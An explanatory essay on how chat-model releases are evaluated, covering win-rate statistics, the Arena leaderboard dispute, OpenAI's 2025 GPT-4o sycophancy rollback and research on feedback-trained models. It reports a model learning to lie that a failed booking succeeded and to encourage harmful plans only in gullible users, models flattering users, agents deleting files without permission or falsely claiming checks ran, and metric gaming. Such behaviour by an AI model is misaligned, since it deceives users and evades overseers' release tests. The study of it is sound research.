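After that failure, OpenAI described how it decides whether to release a new version of the model in ChatGPT. Its developers first test many small changes to the training separately. They then combine the changes into a single candidate and evaluate it.

In offline evaluations, a candidate model answers fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness, and no users take part. Developers can run the same tests on every candidate and easily spot a fall in the score. But the tests detect only the problems that developers thought to test for. For example, a mathematics test will not show that a model has started flattering its users.

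Expert testers look for the remaining problems. At OpenAI, experienced designers of the model's behaviour who know the Model Spec well do these "vibe checks". One might type in the message about the failed test and notice within five conversations that the model now keeps telling users how brave they are. But the tester can't tell how often this will happen among millions of users or whether they will mind.

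Candidate models also have to pass safety evaluations. At the time of OpenAI's account, the evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm that malicious users might attempt. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, and measured made-up facts and deception mainly to track its progress. For its most capable models, it added red-teaming by staff and outsiders, and tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

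The last step is an A/B test, in which a small share of users gets the candidate model while the others keep the current one. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers side by side, and patterns of use. Users bring their own problems to the trial, so it can cover requests that are missing from a fixed test set. But a short trial reveals only effects that appear quickly, and the ratings reflect only the users who give them.

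### Reading a win rate

Side-by-side choices give a win rate, like the 57% of everyday queries on which OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o. Leaderboards usually express the same result in Elo points, a scale that comes from chess:

Elo difference = 400 × log10(P ÷ (1 − P))

P is the win rate and log10 is the logarithm to base 10. For a 57% win rate, P ÷ (1 − P) is 1.33 and its logarithm is 0.122, so the difference is 400 × 0.122, or about 49 Elo points. The Elo difference is the Bradley-Terry score gap multiplied by about 174.

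The lead could also be luck. If two models are equally good and testers compare them 100 times, one of them will lead by at least 57 to 43 about one time in five. To plan a test, a developer therefore picks two probabilities. One is the risk of declaring a winner when the models are equal, usually 5% (the significance level). The other is the chance of detecting a real lead, usually 80% (the power). The number of comparisons needed is then about

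n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(P × (1 − P))) ÷ (P − 0.5))²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. For a true win rate of 57%, the numerator is 1.396. Dividing it by 0.07 gives 19.9, and squaring that gives about 400 comparisons.

| True win rate | Elo difference | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 |
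| 57% | 49 | 400 |
| 60% | 70 | 190 |
| 63.2% | 94 | 110 |
| 70% | 147 | 47 |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. Developers often make small updates, so they need thousands of comparisons to tell whether an update helped. The formula also assumes that the comparisons are independent. If 20 testers judge 20 pairs each, and judgements by the same tester have a correlation of 0.1, the 400 comparisons contain about as much information as 138 independent ones, which is too few to detect a 57% win rate reliably.

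Even a precise win rate is an average over prompts. A model that wins 60% of the time on nine-tenths of the prompts and 30% of the time on the rest has a win rate of 57%. If that last tenth is medical questions, the developer has made the model worse on the prompts that matter most.

Rare failures barely affect the figure either. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand replies, there is a 67% chance that no tester will see one in 400 comparisons.

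Testers also choose between responses right after reading them. A student may prefer reassurance at first, then wish after retaking an exam that the assistant had suggested a study plan. A win rate measures what people like, so if they like flattery, a more flattering model will win more often.

### Public voting and its critics

Anyone can take part in comparisons like these on Arena, the source of the Chatbot Arena data that Wen and colleagues used. The website began under that name in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them or for a tie. The site fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes and publishes a ranking. Visitors can ask whatever they like, so new questions keep arriving and a developer can't prepare for them all.

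Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the ranking favoured a few large companies. They studied 2 million votes on 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025. Arena let developers test unreleased variants anonymously and publish only the score of the one they chose. Singh and colleagues counted 27 variants from Meta shortly before it launched Llama 4, and ten from Google.

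This is best-of-N applied to whole models. Every score includes some luck, so the best of several scores tends to be too high. The researchers entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between the two. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage, putting it at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. These figures can't both be right for the same simulation, because adding variants can only raise the expected best score.

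They also complained that data from the site was shared unequally. They estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from none to 70%, its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts. The added data did little to improve its performance on other tasks.

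Arena disputed much of this. It said the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. It pointed out that the two copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, and objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge instead of voters. It also said any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, under a policy it had published in March 2024.

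A rough calculation supports Arena's position on the effect of luck. The margins of error in the researchers' test were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. The top score among 27 identical models would then be about 22 points too high on average, which would make a 50% win rate look like 53%. An error of that size is enough to change a model's rank, but it is far less than 100 points, and new votes would gradually remove it.

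New votes would not correct the score of a variant that appeals to voters for the wrong reasons. Meta had entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that Arena called "a customized model to optimize for human preference" in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Arena said Meta should have made this clearer. According to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*, the ordinary version did significantly worse. Although the customised model's votes were real, people could learn little from them about the model they could download.

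Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies at the top of the ranking and had entered its own models. LMArena (2026) announced in January that it sells evaluations to AI developers, and that OpenAI, Google and xAI use its results to improve their models. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* relays a TechCrunch report that Arena's annualized revenue reached $100 million in June 2026, up from $30 million at the time of the January announcement.

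### How the leaderboard works now

Arena has adopted some of the recommendations. By September 2025, LMArena was publishing a list of retired models and marking a score as preliminary if the votes predated the model's release. Singh and colleagues also proposed that developers never be able to hide a score, and that each test only a limited number of variants at once, such as three. Under the policy it published in April 2026, Arena still allows several private variants, shares the results only with the developer, and lets the developer withdraw a model during testing. It also still gives developers conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models.

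The voters have biases as well. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-to-one chats into comparisons. In Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company reports that voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left, and favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena corrects for this by adding a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry formula:

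P(left wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(rL − rR + b)))

Here rL and rR are the scores of the left and right models, and b is the advantage of being on the left. If b were 0.08, the left model would win 52% of votes against an equally good model, which would look like a lead of 14 Elo points. Estimating b from the votes removes that lead from the scores. The method corrects only biases that someone has identified and recorded, such as position, and flattery is much harder to record.

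In July 2026 Arena launched a ranking that combines preference with factual accuracy. This should help when voters pick a confident but wrong answer, though how much it helps depends on how well the accuracy check works. Replacing voters with AI judges would introduce another bias, since Arena reports that these judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose them.

### The GPT-4o update, step by step

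OpenAI published two accounts of the April 2025 update. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared shortly after the company withdrew the update, and a longer one followed on 2 May.

The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and to add more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

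An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, the ratings signal favours the flattering answer by 0.6, and two other changes favour it by 0.3 and 0.2. With any one of these changes, the frank answer stays ahead by at least 0.4 points, so a developer who tested each change separately would find nothing wrong. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.1, and optimisation can then turn that small lead into a habit.

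The candidate did well in the offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the deployment tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made them part of its release checks. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy as a problem, though some were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off".

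OpenAI launched the model because its numbers were good, despite a few people's unease, and later called the launch "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

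The trial probably could not have caught the problem, because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. The update rewarded answers that get a thumbs-up, and the trial measured, among other things, how often users gave one. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a test can expose over-optimisation only if it measures something that the training did not reward.

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". Neither post reports a test that separates the effects of the changes, such as retraining the model without the ratings signal. The explanation is plausible and fits the theory of how sycophancy grows, but outsiders can't check it. The posts also don't make clear how much OpenAI had used ratings before. The first describes them as a normal part of teaching OpenAI's models, while the second describes the ratings signal in this update as an addition.

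In the two posts, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and poor personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good
- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let some volunteers try new versions early and give feedback
- announce small updates as well as large ones, and explain their known limitations
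- give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using their feedback
- let users choose between several default personalities

The first promise would have made the most difference in April, but it is also the hardest to keep. Expert testers will often feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine, and OpenAI gave no rule for when their unease should stop a launch. Letting users choose a personality may not help much against sycophancy, because those who like flattery can choose one that flatters them.

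### An earlier warning from simulated users

About five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model directly on user approval in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Other language models played the users. The training method needs only a good or bad label for each answer, such as a thumbs rating. The model talked to the simulated users, the researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, and they repeated the process with the updated model.

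The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training and almost always behaved well. Within a few rounds of training, it learned harmful ways of getting good ratings. In one setting, users asked it to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users who were told about the error tended to give a bad rating, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, and the model learned to provide it.

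At first every simulated user rewarded such answers, which is unrealistic. The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy-like setting "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. Their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

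A release test would easily miss this. Among 400 comparisons with users drawn at random, about eight would come from that 2%, and those eight people would vote for the harmful model. The model trained with 2% gameable users also scored the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

Two remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety data until it made up as much as three-quarters of the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy-like setting, though it improved the benchmark scores. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about the ticket and started talking users out of the trip.

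Williams and colleagues ran no tests with real users, partly for ethical reasons. Their simulated users probably rewarded harm much more consistently than real people do, so a model trained on real users' feedback would need more data to learn the same behavior. But their argument about the difference between raters and users doesn't depend on the simulation. A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater, so it can only learn what works on raters in general. It can learn a lot about a user from their messages, and more if it remembers past conversations. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

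### What flattery does to people who ask for advice

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models users prefer for personal advice are also better for them. They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama 3, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, and compared this with how often people did. Another language model classified the answers, and the researchers checked its reliability.

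| Questions | Number | Models endorse the user | People endorse the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 48% more often than people | 39% |
| Reddit posts whose authors the community judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Statements about harmful actions, such as forging a signature | 6,560 | 47% | – |

Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This is probably a difference in percentage points, because 49 is the average of 48, 51 and 47, and a relative increase from zero is undefined. The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers selected posts where the community had found the author at fault. Developers have since replaced some of these models, including GPT-4o, so the figures may not describe today's assistants.

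Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute, such as one where most Reddit users had blamed them, and read an answer that either endorsed their behaviour or didn't. In the third, 800 participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model for eight rounds. Half of the conversations were with a sycophantic version of the model, which endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems did.

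| Change with the sycophantic model (scale of 1 to 7) | First imagined dispute study | Second imagined dispute study | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, as expected when people already have their own view of what happened, but they were still clear after one conversation. In messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received a frank answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one. Whether the answer's tone was warm or neutral made no difference to these judgements, and neither did telling participants that the answer came from a person instead of an AI system.

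Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the sycophantic model more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Some described it as "objective" or "fair". A developer who compared the two versions in an A/B test would therefore have picked the one that made people less willing to apologise.

This is also a problem for OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. If people want to return to a model that flatters them, their continued use may look like satisfaction. A developer would have to ask about something else, such as whether the advice had helped with the dispute a month later.

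An important weakness of the study is that it compared the flattering model only with one that disapproved of the participant's behaviour. There was no neutral version because participants often took neutral answers as approval. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gap came from flattery making people more certain and how much from criticism making them less certain. It also measured people's intentions straight after the conversation, not whether they apologised later. Cheng and colleagues add that all the participants were in the United States and that people in other cultures may respond differently.

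The first part of the study could easily become a release check. A developer could run the old model and the candidate on the same 2,000 Reddit posts and compare how often each endorses the author. If the rates are near 50%, 2,000 posts should reliably reveal a change of four to five percentage points. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require behavioural audits of this kind before a model is released. Such a test would not detect a model that flatters only a small group of users, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, unless the prompts resembled those users' messages.

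### The case for listening to users

OpenAI did not conclude that it should stop using ratings. It said that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. A user who asked for a table and got an essay knows this better than a rater would. Williams and colleagues, who criticize using ratings this way, say it appeals to developers because the ratings cost nothing, arrive continuously, and can help a model adapt to each person.

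Users also find problems that nobody has tested for. OpenAI's own checks missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o, but within a few days of launch the company noticed that something was wrong through monitoring that included user feedback. Users' ratings of single answers probably helped cause the problem, while their complaints about the model's personality, which may draw on dozens of conversations, helped reveal it.

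This suggests using negative and positive feedback differently. Thumbs-down ratings and complaints help find failures, which a person can examine before anyone changes the model. Thumbs-up ratings are riskier as a reward, because the model can get them through flattery. If a developer does train on ratings, it should judge the result with other kinds of evidence, such as expert testing or a measure of sycophancy.

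Some developers combine users' votes with explicit criteria. In October 2026 Arena described training image generators on 5 million of its visitors' votes together with rubrics. A rubric could help by checking, for example, whether a picture contains the requested objects. One of the generators, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on Arena's own image ranking. Visitors to the same site supplied the training votes and judged the result, so the ranking is weak evidence that the images are better in ways that voters overlook.

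Arena also tries to learn from what people do instead of what they say they like. Since June 2026 it has ranked AI agents partly by signals from real sessions, such as whether users download the files an agent produces, ask it to try again or express disapproval. In October it added an Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions on failures such as deleting files without permission or falsely claiming to have run checks. A user who can't see these failures may well give the agent a thumbs-up.

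Signals from behaviour can also mislead. Arena explained in September 2026 that its score for how well an agent follows directions had counted only whether the agent fixed a mistake straight after a user's correction. An agent therefore had more chances to earn credit the more mistakes it made, and earned none if it got everything right the first time. An agent trained on this score could have raised it by making mistakes that were easy to fix. Arena now scores every turn that it can judge.
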